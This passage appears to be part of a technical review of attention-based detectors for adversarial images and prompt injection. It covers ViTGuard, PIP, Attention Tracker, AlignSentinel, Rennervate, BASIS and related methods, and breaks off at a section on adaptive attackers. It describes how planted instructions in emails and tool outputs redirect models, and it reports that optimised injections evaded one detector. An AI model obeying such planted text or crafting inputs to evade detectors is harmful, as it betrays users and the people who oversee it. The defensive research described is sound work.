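SGM is a much weaker attack than PGD, but it causes far more undetected errors. PGD turned every ViT-32 prediction on Tiny-ImageNet into an error, but the detector missed only 0.1% of them. SGM, which requires no access to the classifier, cut accuracy from 84.7% to 37.7%, fooling the model on about 56% of the images it had classified correctly. The detector missed 87% of those errors, so SGM still fooled the model undetected on about 48% of those images. Testing a detector only against the strongest attack on the undefended model can therefore be misleading.

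ViTGuard is also slow relative to the classifier. The MAE took 2.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.2 for ViT-16, and the classifier has to run again on the reconstruction. The need for clean training data is less of an obstacle. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned an MAE from Tiny-ImageNet on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and detected nearly all FGSM and Patch-Fool attacks at a 5% false positive rate, though some other attacks required more data.

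### Masking the patches with the most attention

Liu, Guo and colleagues, who published ARMRO in 2023, observed that adversarial patches typically start to attract attention in a transformer's middle layers. ARMRO finds the patches with suspiciously high attention in those layers and covers them with the average of the input, and the classifier then labels the masked input. Unlike ViTGuard, ARMRO needs no reconstruction, and it is meant to recover the correct label rather than reject the input.

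Sun and colleagues ran ARMRO on ViT-16, covering the five patches with the highest attention in each image. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its fooling rates for Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool were between 3.9% and 9.8%. ViTGuard's were below 1%, at a false positive rate of 1%. (Their definition of ARMRO's fooling rate refers to "correctly classified" attacked images, but the comparison makes sense only if it means misclassified ones.)

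This comparison favours ViTGuard somewhat, because rejecting an image is easier than classifying it correctly with parts missing. ARMRO's fooling rate counts every image that stays misclassified, even if ARMRO covered all the altered patches. But the test also suited ARMRO, because the attacks were designed to raise attention on the altered patches, and ARMRO's five covers were enough for the four patches altered. Against a patch that works mainly through its value vectors, ARMRO's ranking by attention could lead it to cover the wrong part of the image. ARMRO could also cover an important part of a clean image, and the fooling rates don't include any loss of accuracy on clean images.

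### Training a detector on attacked images

*PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector to recognise attacked images directly. The detector takes the transformer's output for the CLS token, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results to decide whether the image is clean or attacked. This single linear layer adds little computation because the classifier has already computed its inputs.

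Protego doesn't take an attention map as input, although Wu and colleagues present it as a use of attention. They used attention rollout only to make pictures, which showed the model's focus moving from a bird's head and beak to the edges of the image when the image was attacked. Protego is therefore closer to ViTGuard's CLS detector than to its attention detector, though Protego classifies a single vector instead of measuring how much a CLS vector changes when the image is partly rebuilt.

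Wu and colleagues tested the detector on ImageNet with three classifiers and six attacks, including PGD, CW and Patch-Fool. Its AUC ranged from 0.979 to 1 on a ViT with 16-pixel patches, from 0.950 to 1 on DeiT-tiny, and from 0.925 to 0.997 on a ViT with 32-pixel patches. These results are good, but the lowest fall slightly short of the abstract's claim that every AUC exceeds 0.95. The only other detector in the results, an older method that examines how activations spread around an input, had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.90.

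The main uncertainty is how well Protego works on attacks it has not trained on. Wu and colleagues state that it can handle unseen attacks, but they don't report results separately for seen and unseen attacks. They also acknowledge that it transfers poorly between models and that they tested it on only one dataset. Another problem is that they define the distinguishing features in the training data as the difference between an attacked image's features and those of its clean original, which a detector doesn't have in use. They say in their discussion that this subtraction is often not applicable.

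### Which attention heads does a text classifier need?

Reconstruction is harder for text, where changing a word can change the meaning. In *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) instead looked at which attention heads a model needs to reach its prediction. They studied the text classifier BERT-Base, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Earlier research had shown that many heads can be removed from such models without much loss. Biju and colleagues removed heads separately for each input and used the set that remained to help detect adversarial inputs.

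To find this set, they multiply the output of each head by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 before the layer joins the heads:

$$\text{Layer}(X)=\text{concat}_i\big[g_i\cdot\text{Head}_i(X)\big]\,W^{O}.$$

Here $X$ holds the token vectors that enter the layer, and $W^O$ is the learned matrix that mixes the heads' outputs. Each gate depends on an adjustable number $p$ through

$$g=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{6}},$$

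which pushes it towards 0 or 1. A $p$ of 0.6 gives a gate of 0.92, and a $p$ of 0.4 gives 0.08.

The model's own parameters stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the 144 values of $p$, separately for each sentence, so that the gated model predicts the same class as the full model. If the sentence is an attack, that class is the wrong one, and the procedure finds the heads that support the error. After ten rounds, the heads whose gates are at least 80% of the largest gate stay on and the rest switch off. Every layer keeps at least one head, and if the reduced model predicts a different class, the cut-off drops until the predictions agree. Usually only 20 to 40 heads remain.

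The detector receives 161 numbers from this procedure:

- The 144 values of $p$.
- Four numbers from a test in which every head in the middle third of the layers is reversed, so that active heads switch off and inactive ones switch on. They record the original class, the new class, the model's confidence, and whether the two classes match.
- Thirteen numbers from small classifiers attached to the first 11 layers of this altered model. They record the 11 predicted classes, how many agree with the original prediction, and how often the prediction changes from one layer to the next.

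Biju and colleagues expected attacked inputs to depend on a more fragile combination of heads, and results from the altered models support this. More than two of the layer classifiers disagreed with the original prediction for 52.5% of attacked inputs, compared with 23.1% of clean ones.

A small neural network then labels the input as clean or attacked. Its training data included 11 kinds of attack, seven that change words and four that change characters, on ten datasets. Three of the datasets cover sentiment, one covers news topics, and six cover how two texts relate, such as whether two questions mean the same thing. The table shows detection accuracy on four of the ten datasets, with the best of four earlier defences for comparison.

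| Dataset | Task | Subnetwork detector | Best earlier defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News topic | 91.8% | 75.6% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 90.7% | 77.6% |
| QQP | Are two questions equivalent? | 75.3% | 73.5% |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 60.2% |

Biju and colleagues report that the detector outperformed the earlier defences on all ten datasets, by an average of 7.45 percentage points. They summarise its accuracy as 80–90%, although it was below 80% on QQP and MNLI and above 90% on AG News and SST-2. They suggest that tasks comparing two texts are harder because the roles of BERT's attention heads overlap more in those tasks.

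These accuracies are less informative than ViTGuard's detection rates because they combine false alarms and missed attacks in one number, so an operator can't tell how many clean texts the detector would reject. The test sets are also small. A fifth of the 5,686 attacked texts across all datasets and attacks were used for testing, an average of about 114 per dataset.

The $p$ values alone gave an accuracy of 82.9% on SST-2, against 74.1% for the reversal test and 64.8% for the layer classifiers. But when Biju and colleagues plotted the sets of active heads, the clearest clusters corresponded to the predicted class. Within each cluster, attacked sentences were only moderately separate from clean ones. Which heads a sentence needs seems to mostly reflect the predicted class, so the detector has to rely on a weaker signal within each class.

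To test the detector on unfamiliar attacks, Biju and colleagues trained it on only some of the 11 kinds of attack. Its accuracy on the remaining kinds was 57% to 67% after training on a quarter of them, 62% to 73% after training on half, and 67% to 84% after training on three quarters. They attribute most of the drop to having less training data, since accuracy on all attacks fell by about as much as accuracy on the unseen ones.

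Another of their experiments suggests that the variety of attacks is a cause. The detector still beat the earlier defences on most datasets when trained on 40% of the examples, but on only two of ten when trained on half of the attack types, even though it probably had more examples to learn from in the second case. A defender would need to collect many kinds of attack and then run a separate optimisation for each incoming text.

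### Asking a vision-language model an irrelevant question

Vision-language models accept any image and any question, so their attention varies even more than a classifier's. *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) removes one source of variation by asking the same question about every image, with "Is there a clock?" as the main probe. PIP uses only the model's attention to the image as the model starts to reply, not the answer itself.

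Zhang and colleagues developed PIP on InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from 2023. InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 tokens and passes them to a language model, here one with 32 layers. In each layer, PIP records the attention from the first word of the answer to each image token, keeping only the largest value among the heads. This gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers per image. A support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that separates two groups with a boundary, then uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or attacked.

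They chose a yes/no question because attention to clean images was more regular for such questions than for questions about numbers or open questions. Attacks changed attention in fairly simple ways. A decision tree that used just two of the 1,024 numbers caught 90% of attacked images, and in a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 86% of the images it flagged had been attacked.

Zhang and colleagues trained the SVM on 5,000 clean photographs of everyday scenes from COCO and on 5,000 attacked versions of them. The attacks used PGD to disrupt the language model's output, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. They then tested the same SVM on other images and attacks, including PGD aimed only at the image encoder, the part that first processes the picture.

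They report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of attacked images that the detector catches. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so they tested 1,000 clean images with either 1,000 or 100 attacked ones. The false positive rates in the table follow from their figures.

| Test images | Attack | Recall (equal mix) | Precision (equal mix) | Precision (10 clean to 1 attacked) | False positive rate |
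|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | PGD, language model | 96.5% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 1% |
| COCO | CW, language model | 97.8% | 99.0% | 90.8% | 1% |
| COCO | PGD, image encoder | 100% | 90.9% | 50.0% | 10% |
| ImageNet | PGD, language model | 93.8% | 90.4% | 48.7% | 10% |
| ImageNet | CW, language model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 49.2% | 10% |
| ImageNet | PGD, image encoder | 100% | 90.9% | 50.0% | 10% |

Recall is high throughout, even for attacks not used in training, but false alarms are a problem. On ImageNet, when one image in eleven is an attack, about half of all alarms are false.

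Zhang and colleagues attribute the 10% false positive rate on COCO to the mismatch between the attacks used for training and testing. This can't be the full explanation. A false positive rate depends only on clean images, so the same SVM should raise the same number of false alarms on COCO whatever attack it is tested against. The unusual COCO result matches the ImageNet result for the same attack in every reported figure, which suggests a copying error. A simpler explanation for the remaining results is that the SVM learned what attention looks like on COCO photographs, so clean images from another source trigger false alarms ten times as often.

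To reduce false alarms, Zhang and colleagues added two more probes, "Is this in the United States?" and "Is this photo an action shot?", each with its own SVM. On ImageNet, they rejected an image only if all three SVMs flagged it. The false positive rate fell from 10% to 5.7%, while recall for PGD on the language model fell from 93.8% to 90.3%. On COCO, they rejected an image if two of the three flagged it, and the false positive rate was 1.2%, no better than the 1% with a single probe.

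Weak attacks are harder to detect. PIP's recall was 38% when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 2/255, 83% at 4/255, and 98.5% at 16/255. Some of the missed images may have been harmless, because Zhang and colleagues appear to have counted every perturbed image, including those that did not change the model's answer.

They also tested PIP on 200 attacked images that other researchers had made to fool commercial chatbots without access to the models. Depending on the version of InstructBLIP, PIP caught 98% to 100% of them, and when attacked and clean images were mixed equally, 90% to 96% of the images it flagged were attacked. This test is more realistic than the others because neither the images nor the attack resembled the training data. PIP must be retrained for each model, though, because layers and attention patterns differ. All the models tested belong to the BLIP-2 and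 InstructBLIP family, so the results may not hold for models that represent images differently.

### Detection from a model's responses

A more recent detector uses many prompts but does not read attention. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses CLIP-style models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector scores each image against a fixed set of general prompts in seven categories and reduces the scores to 43 numbers. These describe, for instance, how strongly the image matches each category, whether related prompts get similar scores, and how much the scores change after a slight shift or blur. A small neural network then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

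This network's AUC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995 across three datasets and three models when it was trained and tested on the same kind of attack. When it was trained only on PGD and tested on four other attacks, its AUC ranged from 0.901 to 0.998. Like PIP, it needs attacked images for training but can recognise some attacks it was not trained on.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe PIP as related work, but they compare their detector only with ones that use confidence or an image's position among the model's internal representations. A direct comparison with PIP would be difficult because PIP records the attention of an answer's first word, and CLIP-style models produce matching scores rather than text.

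Their comparison with four position-based detectors did let the attackers take the detector into account. Response profiles had a mean AUC of 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset, while the best of the other detectors had 0.693 and 0.752. Results were more mixed against confidence, which uses the model's highest class probability as the score. On STL-10, confidence had AUCs as low as 0.583 for CW, while response profiles stayed above 0.97. On Tiny-ImageNet with one of the three models, confidence reached 0.995 for CW and response profiles only 0.917.

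## How can attention reveal a prompt injection?

A prompt injection can draw a language model's attention away from its original instruction. A detector can measure this shift because the developer knows which tokens contain that instruction. For example, if an email assistant is told to "Summarise this email" and the email contains a planted instruction, the detector can check how much attention still goes to those three words. Image detectors have no such known tokens to check, so ViTGuard has to build an approximate clean copy of the image for comparison.

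### Choosing the heads and scoring an input

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) examined the attention of the prompt's last token, because the model uses that token's final vector to choose the first word of its reply. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, they compared ordinary prompts with prompts containing an injection. In certain heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, the injection sharply reduced attention to the instruction and increased attention to the injected text. This shift, which they named the distraction effect, was larger for kinds of attack that succeeded more often. They did not test whether restoring the lost attention would stop an attack, so the shift may be a by-product of the model's error rather than its cause.

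Their detector, Attention Tracker, uses only the heads in which the effect is clearest. Let $a_i^{l,h}$ be the attention weight that the last token gives to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The head's total attention to the instruction $I$ is

$$s_{l,h}=\sum_{i\in I}a_i^{l,h}.$$

To find suitable heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and used "Say", followed by a random word, as the instruction. They made an attacked copy of each sentence by appending a stock phrase that tells the model to ignore its instruction and say something else. For each head, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $s_{l,h}$ over the clean sentences and over the attacked ones. They kept the head if

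$$(\mu_{\text{clean}}-k\,\sigma_{\text{clean}})-(\mu_{\text{attacked}}+k\,\sigma_{\text{attacked}})>0,\qquad k=4.$$

The rule selects a head only if the gap between the two groups is large compared with the variation within each. Suppose one head's attention to the instruction averages 0.60 on clean sentences and 0.20 on attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The left side is $0.48-0.36=0.12$, so the head qualifies. Another head's average drops almost as far, from 0.60 to 0.25, but its standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.06. The left side is then $0.28-0.49=-0.21$, so the rule excludes this head.

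About 0.3% of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads qualify, or roughly three. On one test set, averaging over these heads instead of all heads raised the AUC from 0.821 to 0.986. A stricter rule with $k=5$ left about one head and reduced the AUC to 0.869.

For a new input, Attention Tracker averages the attention to the instruction over the set $H$ of selected heads. This is the focus score:

$$FS=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(l,h)\in H}s_{l,h}.$$

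If the score is below a threshold $t$, the system rejects the input. In the email example, suppose the three words of the instruction receive attention weights of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.10 in the first of three selected heads, for a total of 0.55. If the other two heads have totals of 0.62 and 0.48, the focus score is 0.55. With an injection in the email, the totals might drop to 0.21, 0.30 and 0.15, for a focus score of 0.22. A threshold of 0.4 would separate the two emails. The model already computes these weights when it reads the prompt, so the detector doesn't have to run it a second time.

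### The original results

Hung and colleagues tested five open models from 2024 on two datasets. From Open-Prompt-Injection, they used five of the seven language tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, and four of the five styles of injection, which gave 2,000 test prompts. The other dataset, from the company deepset, is a public collection of ordinary and hostile prompts. The table compares Attention Tracker's AUC with the AUCs of two other methods that also need no training. "Self-check" asks the model whether the data look safe. "Known answer" tells the model to repeat a known word while ignoring the data, and treats failure as a sign of injection.

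| Model | Open-Prompt-Injection: Attention Tracker | Known answer | Self-check | deepset: Attention Tracker | Known answer | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Phi-3 3B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

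Two commercial text classifiers were less consistent. Meta's Prompt-Guard had an AUC of 0.97 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.75 on deepset, while Protect AI's detector had AUCs of 0.69 and 0.90, respectively.

The deepset result is less general than it looks. The deepset prompts have no separate instruction, so Hung and colleagues put "Say xxxxxx" before each one, the same instruction they had used to select the heads. When they tried other instructions with Qwen2, the AUC ranged from 0.893 to 0.979, and "Say xxxxxx" gave the highest value. They reported only AUC, which doesn't show whether one threshold would work for different applications.

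### What a single number leaves out

For a 500-token prompt, the 1,024 heads of Llama 3 8B produce about 128 million attention weights, counting only each token's attention to itself and earlier tokens. Attention Tracker reduces these to one score by adding up the last token's attention to the instruction. The score leaves out every other token's attention and doesn't record where the rest of the last token's attention went, so it can't identify the hostile words in a long email.

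Averaging over heads can also hide a change. If attention to the instruction falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in one head and rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in another, the average is 0.4 both times. The selection rule avoids this by keeping only heads in which attention falls, but it discards evidence from heads in which attention rises.

A low focus score also doesn't show why attention moved. Legitimate data often contain instructions. A grammar checker, for example, may return "simplify complex sentences" to a writing assistant, and this text might draw attention away from the user's request without conflicting with it.

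### Separating hostile instructions from harmless ones

In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier with three classes. In one of their examples, a user asks a shopping assistant for discount coupons. A web search might return a plain list of coupons, which is data without an instruction. It might return the list with advice to try the coupons at checkout, which is an instruction that fits the user's request. Or it might return text that tells the assistant to help with a resale scam, which is the only attack of the three.

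AlignSentinel's classifier uses the attention from every token of the incoming text to every token of the instruction that should take priority. That instruction is the user's prompt if the incoming text is a tool's response, or the system prompt, where the developer sets the rules, if the incoming text is the user's prompt. Each pair of tokens has one attention weight per head.

Jia and colleagues tried two ways of combining the pairs. "Avg-first" averages each head's weights over all pairs, then passes the averages to a small neural network. "Enc-first" processes each pair with a small network before averaging. The order matters because different patterns can have the same average. Two pairs with weights of 0 and 0.8 average 0.4, and so do two pairs with 0.4 each. If the network first computes how far each weight exceeds 0.5, the averages become 0.15 and 0, and the classifier can tell the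 patterns apart.

GPT-4o wrote the training and test data for 80 imaginary agents, ten in each of eight domains such as coding, shopping and teaching. In each domain, eight agents supplied the training data and the other two supplied the test data. Each domain had 1,600 training examples for direct injection, where the user's prompt conflicts with the system prompt, and 3,200 for indirect injection through a tool.

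The comparison included Attention Tracker, Prompt-Guard 2 and DataSentinel, a language model that Jia and others had previously fine-tuned to detect injections. Jia and colleagues also trained two earlier methods on their own training data. One is a text classifier, and the other uses the change in the model's internal activations when it reads the data. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the eight domains, in percent, with Qwen3-8B as the protected model. Harmless instructions count as clean inputs.

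| Detector | Direct: false positives | Direct: false negatives | Indirect: false positives | Indirect: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard 2 | 0–1 | 95–100 | 0 | 70–100 |
| DataSentinel | 18–66 | 31–73 | 0–48 | 0–31 |
| Activation classifier | 4–33 | 9–40 | 1–37 | 10–39 |
| Text classifier | 0–25 | 0–72 | 0–3 | 0–17 |
| Attention Tracker | 0–2 | 49–95 | 1–15 | 1–49 |
| AlignSentinel, Avg-first | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
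| AlignSentinel, Enc-first | 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |

AlignSentinel made almost no errors, but the same language model had written the training and test examples to the same specifications. The text classifier, which uses only the words, also did well on indirect injection and made no errors in four of the eight domains, so many of these attacks must be recognisable from their wording. The results on direct injection are stronger evidence that attention helps, because the text classifier missed up to 72% of those attacks.

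Separating harmless instructions from plain data seems to help the classifier only a little. When Jia and colleagues merged these two classes, the false positive rate for indirect injection rose from 0–1% to 0–4%, and the classifier still beat the other detectors. Most of its advantage over them probably comes from training on attention in all heads.

AlignSentinel made more errors on data from other sources. IHEval tests whether models follow the right instruction when two conflict. On its tasks with conflicting rules, Avg-first with Qwen3-8B had a false positive rate of 8% and a false negative rate of 14%, while Enc-first had 3% and 4%. On Open-Prompt-Injection, the false positive rate was 3%, 9% or 15% for Avg-first and 0%, 2% or 6% for Enc-first, depending on the protected model.

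### Finding and removing the injected words

Rejecting a poisoned email protects the assistant, but the user still doesn't get a summary. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, tried to remove the injection and keep the rest. Their system, Rennervate, works in five steps:

1. Let the model begin its reply, and record the attention from each of the first 32 response tokens to each token of the data, in every head.
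2. For each data token, combine these weights over the response tokens and then over the heads. At both stages, Rennervate uses learned importance values and computes a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation.
3. Use a small neural network to score the data token as clean or injected.
4. Average the scores over five neighbouring tokens, and report an attack if more than five tokens in a row still look injected.
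5. Delete the tokens that look injected, so that the model can carry out the user's task on the remaining text.

The averaging in step 4 removes isolated errors, since an injected instruction normally occupies a continuous stretch of text. On Dolly, an open model from 2023, using more response tokens also raised detection accuracy, from 81% with one token to 93% with two and 98% with 16. A detector that uses only the attention used to generate the first response token may therefore miss a lot of evidence.

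Zhong and colleagues built FIPI, a dataset with 100,000 injected texts and 10,000 clean ones. Each injection asks a simple question with a known answer, such as the name of the first month. An attack succeeds if the answer appears in the reply. They reserved 5,000 texts of each kind for testing and trained on the rest. The next table gives detection results on the test set, followed by the share of attacks that succeeded in a sample of 1,000 injected texts, before and after removal.

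| Protected model | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM | 99.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 85.9% | 0.1% |
| Dolly | 97.9% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 72.1% | 0.0% |
| Falcon | 99.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 67.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 | 99.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.2% |

On Llama 3, Attention Tracker was 83.2% accurate, with 14.0% false positives and 19.5% false negatives. TaskTracker, which classifies changes in the model's activations, was 95.1% accurate. Rennervate had an advantage over Attention Tracker because it was trained on 100,000 texts from the same collection as the test, while Attention Tracker used 60 sentences to choose its attention heads.

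Zhong and colleagues then tested Rennervate on five new combinations of tasks. Accuracy was above 93% in most cases. But with Llama 3, Rennervate missed 35.3% of attacks that planted a sentiment task in data for comparing two sentences. After Rennervate's removal step, 23.9% of those attacks still succeeded, down from 88.2%. With Falcon, it flagged 21.5% of the clean texts in another combination.

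Deleting tokens can also damage the user's task. Zhong and colleagues had an automatic judge compare the model's output on cleaned texts with its output on the same texts before injection. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. On FIPI, the cleaned versions won 44% to 47% of comparisons. When the task was to correct grammar, they won only 2% to 17%. These injections included material for the planted task as well as an instruction, and some of it remained after removal. Wrongly deleting even one word can also spoil a grammar correction.

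### Do the selected heads work in agents?

An agent reads bank records, web pages and other tool outputs that are much longer than the sentences used to choose Attention Tracker's heads. Kawasaki and Lee tested whether those heads still work in this setting in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (October 2026), using the same five models as the original study.

Their hardest test was AgentDojo, which simulates agents that use tools over several steps. They used its banking and Slack tasks and treated the user's request as the instruction and the tool's output as the data. They also used InjecAgent, another set of tool tasks, and LLMail-Inject, a collection of contest attacks on a simulated email assistant. LLMail-Inject has no clean emails, so they made some by having a language model remove the injections.

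Kawasaki and Lee defined each head's focus score as a ratio, with $s(I)$ for attention to the instruction and $s(D)$ for attention to the data:

$$f_{l,h}=\frac{s_{l,h}(I)}{s_{l,h}(I)+s_{l,h}(D)}.$$

Attention Tracker's public code also divides attention to the instruction by the combined attention to the instruction and the data, although the original paper describes a plain sum of attention to the instruction. The ratio leaves out attention to formatting markers. If the instruction receives 0.2, the data 0.1 and the markers 0.7, the sum is 0.2 but the ratio is 0.67. Kawasaki and Lee also corrected an error in that code that could shift token positions by one and misplace the boundaries of the instruction.

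They compared Attention Tracker with a classifier of their own, AttnDA. It uses Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method for separating two groups, to give every head its own weight:

$$g=\sum_{l,h}w_{l,h}\,f_{l,h},\qquad w_{l,h}=\frac{\mu_{\text{attacked}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{(1-\varepsilon)(\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}+\sigma^2_{\text{attacked}})+\varepsilon}.$$

The means and variances are those of the head's focus score, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. A head gets a weight of large magnitude if an attack changes its score a lot compared with the normal variation. The weight is negative if focus on the instruction falls and positive if it rises, so AttnDA can also use the heads that Attention Tracker discards. A high $g$ indicates an attack.

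The table shows the average AUC over the five models. "Synthetic" means Kawasaki and Lee set up the detector with GPT-4 sentences, as in the original study, and "same dataset" means they used other examples from the dataset being tested.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
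| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On AgentDojo, attention heads chosen on short sentences did at best little better than guessing for four of the five models, with AUCs between 0.39 and 0.59. The exception was Gemma 2, with an AUC of 0.83. Choosing new heads on AgentDojo barely helped Attention Tracker, while AttnDA reached 0.94.

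An analysis of the head weights for Qwen2 suggests a reason. On AgentDojo, focus on the instruction rose during attacks in 41.7% of heads, and these heads accounted for 27.1% of the total squared weight. On the other datasets, the figure was at most 3.6%. Attention Tracker excludes such heads by design, so it cannot use their evidence with any choice of $k$ or $t$.

AttnDA still needs training examples from the setting where it will be used. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on one of the other three datasets, its AUC on AgentDojo was only 0.62 to 0.65. The 0.94 AUC is also uncertain because their AgentDojo sample had just 51 cases for training and testing combined. Its 95% interval is 0.84 to 1.00, which reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test cases.

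Kawasaki and Lee attribute the failure to the length and structure of tool outputs. Hung and colleagues, however, had found that longer data hardly lowered the focus score. The two results may be compatible, because AgentDojo's inputs are far longer than deepset's and structured differently. Adding harmless records to short tool outputs would show how much of the failure is due to length.

These AUCs don't show whether a threshold chosen for one application works in another. The best direct evidence is in *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where Attention Tracker wrongly flagged nearly all clean documents in two long-text datasets.

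PIShield uses the last token's hidden state, the vector that the model passes from layer to layer, instead of attention. Zou and colleagues trained its linear classifier on 20,000 texts, some up to 10,000 words long. They report an average false positive rate of 0.5% and an average false negative rate of 1.4%. Kawasaki and Lee also tried a classifier on hidden states, but across different datasets its average AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. Their comparison doesn't establish that attention generalises better than hidden states, because they used only the last layer and much smaller training sets, whereas Zou and colleagues chose the best layer on validation data.

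### Predicting whether the model will obey

Many injections fail because the model continues with the original task. A detector that rejects every injection therefore blocks work the model could have done safely. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this with a detector that also predicts whether an injection will succeed.

BASIS makes both predictions while the model is reading the prompt, whereas Rennervate needs the first words of the reply, by which time a compromised model may have begun to follow the attacker. For each head, BASIS computes essentially the same ratio as Kawasaki and Lee. Two linear classifiers, called probes, use the ratios from all heads. The existence probe estimates the probability that the data contain an injection, and the breach probe estimates the probability that the model will follow it. The system rejects an input only if both probes raise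 an alarm.

During training, a penalty on the probes' weights pushes many of those weights to zero, so each probe relies on only some of the attention heads. The probes can rely on different heads because recognizing an injected instruction and following it are different events.

Qin and colleagues measure unnecessary refusals with FPR-S, the share of harmless injections that the system rejects. They also measure remaining attack success, the share of all injections that get past the system and succeed. Suppose 20 of 100 injections would succeed without a defence. A detector that rejects all 100 lets no attack through, but its FPR-S is 100%. If BASIS rejected 18 of the 20 dangerous injections and 8 of the 80 harmless ones, its FPR-S would be 10% and its remaining attack success 2%. That 2% should be compared with the rate without a defence, which is only 20%.

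In tests with four tasks, six open models and eight types of attack, Qin and colleagues report nearly perfect detection of injections and far fewer unnecessary refusals. Unnecessary refusals fell most when the developer's instruction was already hard to override. They also propose comparing instructions before deployment by averaging each one's breach predictions over many attacks.

If the second probe wrongly predicts that the model will resist an injection, BASIS accepts the injection even though the first probe detected it. An accepted injection also stays in the agent's context, where it might affect a later step. These risks may be acceptable when the agent is writing a summary, but not when it is making a bank transfer.

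### How many alarms are real?

At the earlier example's base rate of one hostile input in 1,000, even a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1% raises mostly false alarms. Per million inputs, it raises 990 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 9% are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is hostile, and the detector has a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of real alarms is

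$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

At this base rate, about 11% of alarms would be real with Rennervate's error rates on Llama 3, compared with 0.6% with Attention Tracker's rates from the same test. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%.

Few of the tests were large enough to confirm such a low rate. AlignSentinel's indirect test had 400 clean inputs in each domain. Even if none of them raised a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%, and at that rate most alarms would still be false.

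False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they check many inputs per task. If an agent reads 50 clean tool outputs and the detector has an independent 1% chance of flagging each one, about 39% of tasks will have at least one false alarm. Removing the suspicious words, as Rennervate does, makes a false alarm less disruptive than it would be if the task stopped. BASIS can reduce the number of false alarms because it rejects an input only if both probes flag it.

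### Access to the attention weights

All of these detectors need access to a model's attention weights. A company that runs its own model has this access, but a customer who can only exchange text with a closed model usually doesn't. Hung and colleagues suggest that providers could share summary figures such as focus scores.

Without such help, the customer can run a smaller open model as a stand-in. The stand-in processes the same prompt, and the detector uses that model's attention weights to decide whether to pass the prompt to the closed model. For Rennervate, Zhong and colleagues suggest ChatGLM-6B, which fits on a single consumer graphics card. Zou and colleagues propose the same arrangement for detection based on hidden states.

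A stand-in model can be enough to detect an injection, because the injection is in the text whichever model reads it. Predicting whether the attack will succeed is harder, because two models can respond differently to the same text. BASIS therefore needs the protected model's own weights.

Even with full access, reading attention takes memory. Many systems compute attention without storing the full maps, for efficiency. When Kawasaki and Lee stored them for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, peak memory rose from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while the classifier on hidden states needed only 2.2. Attention Tracker and AttnDA use only the last token's row, so a more careful implementation could avoid most of this increase. AlignSentinel needs attention from every token of the incoming text, so it can't reduce the maps to a single row.

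## Do attention-based detectors survive attackers who know about them?

An attacker who knows how a detector works can search for an input that succeeds as an attack and also appears clean. Attention-based methods have had very different results against such attackers. Attention Tracker missed 66% to 100% of the injections that an independent group optimised to evade it. ViTGuard stopped most adaptive attacks, but the test had clear weaknesses. AttnTrace, which uses attention to trace an attack after it has succeeded, found the source every time, although the attacks did not target its exact score.

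### Evasion as a second goal

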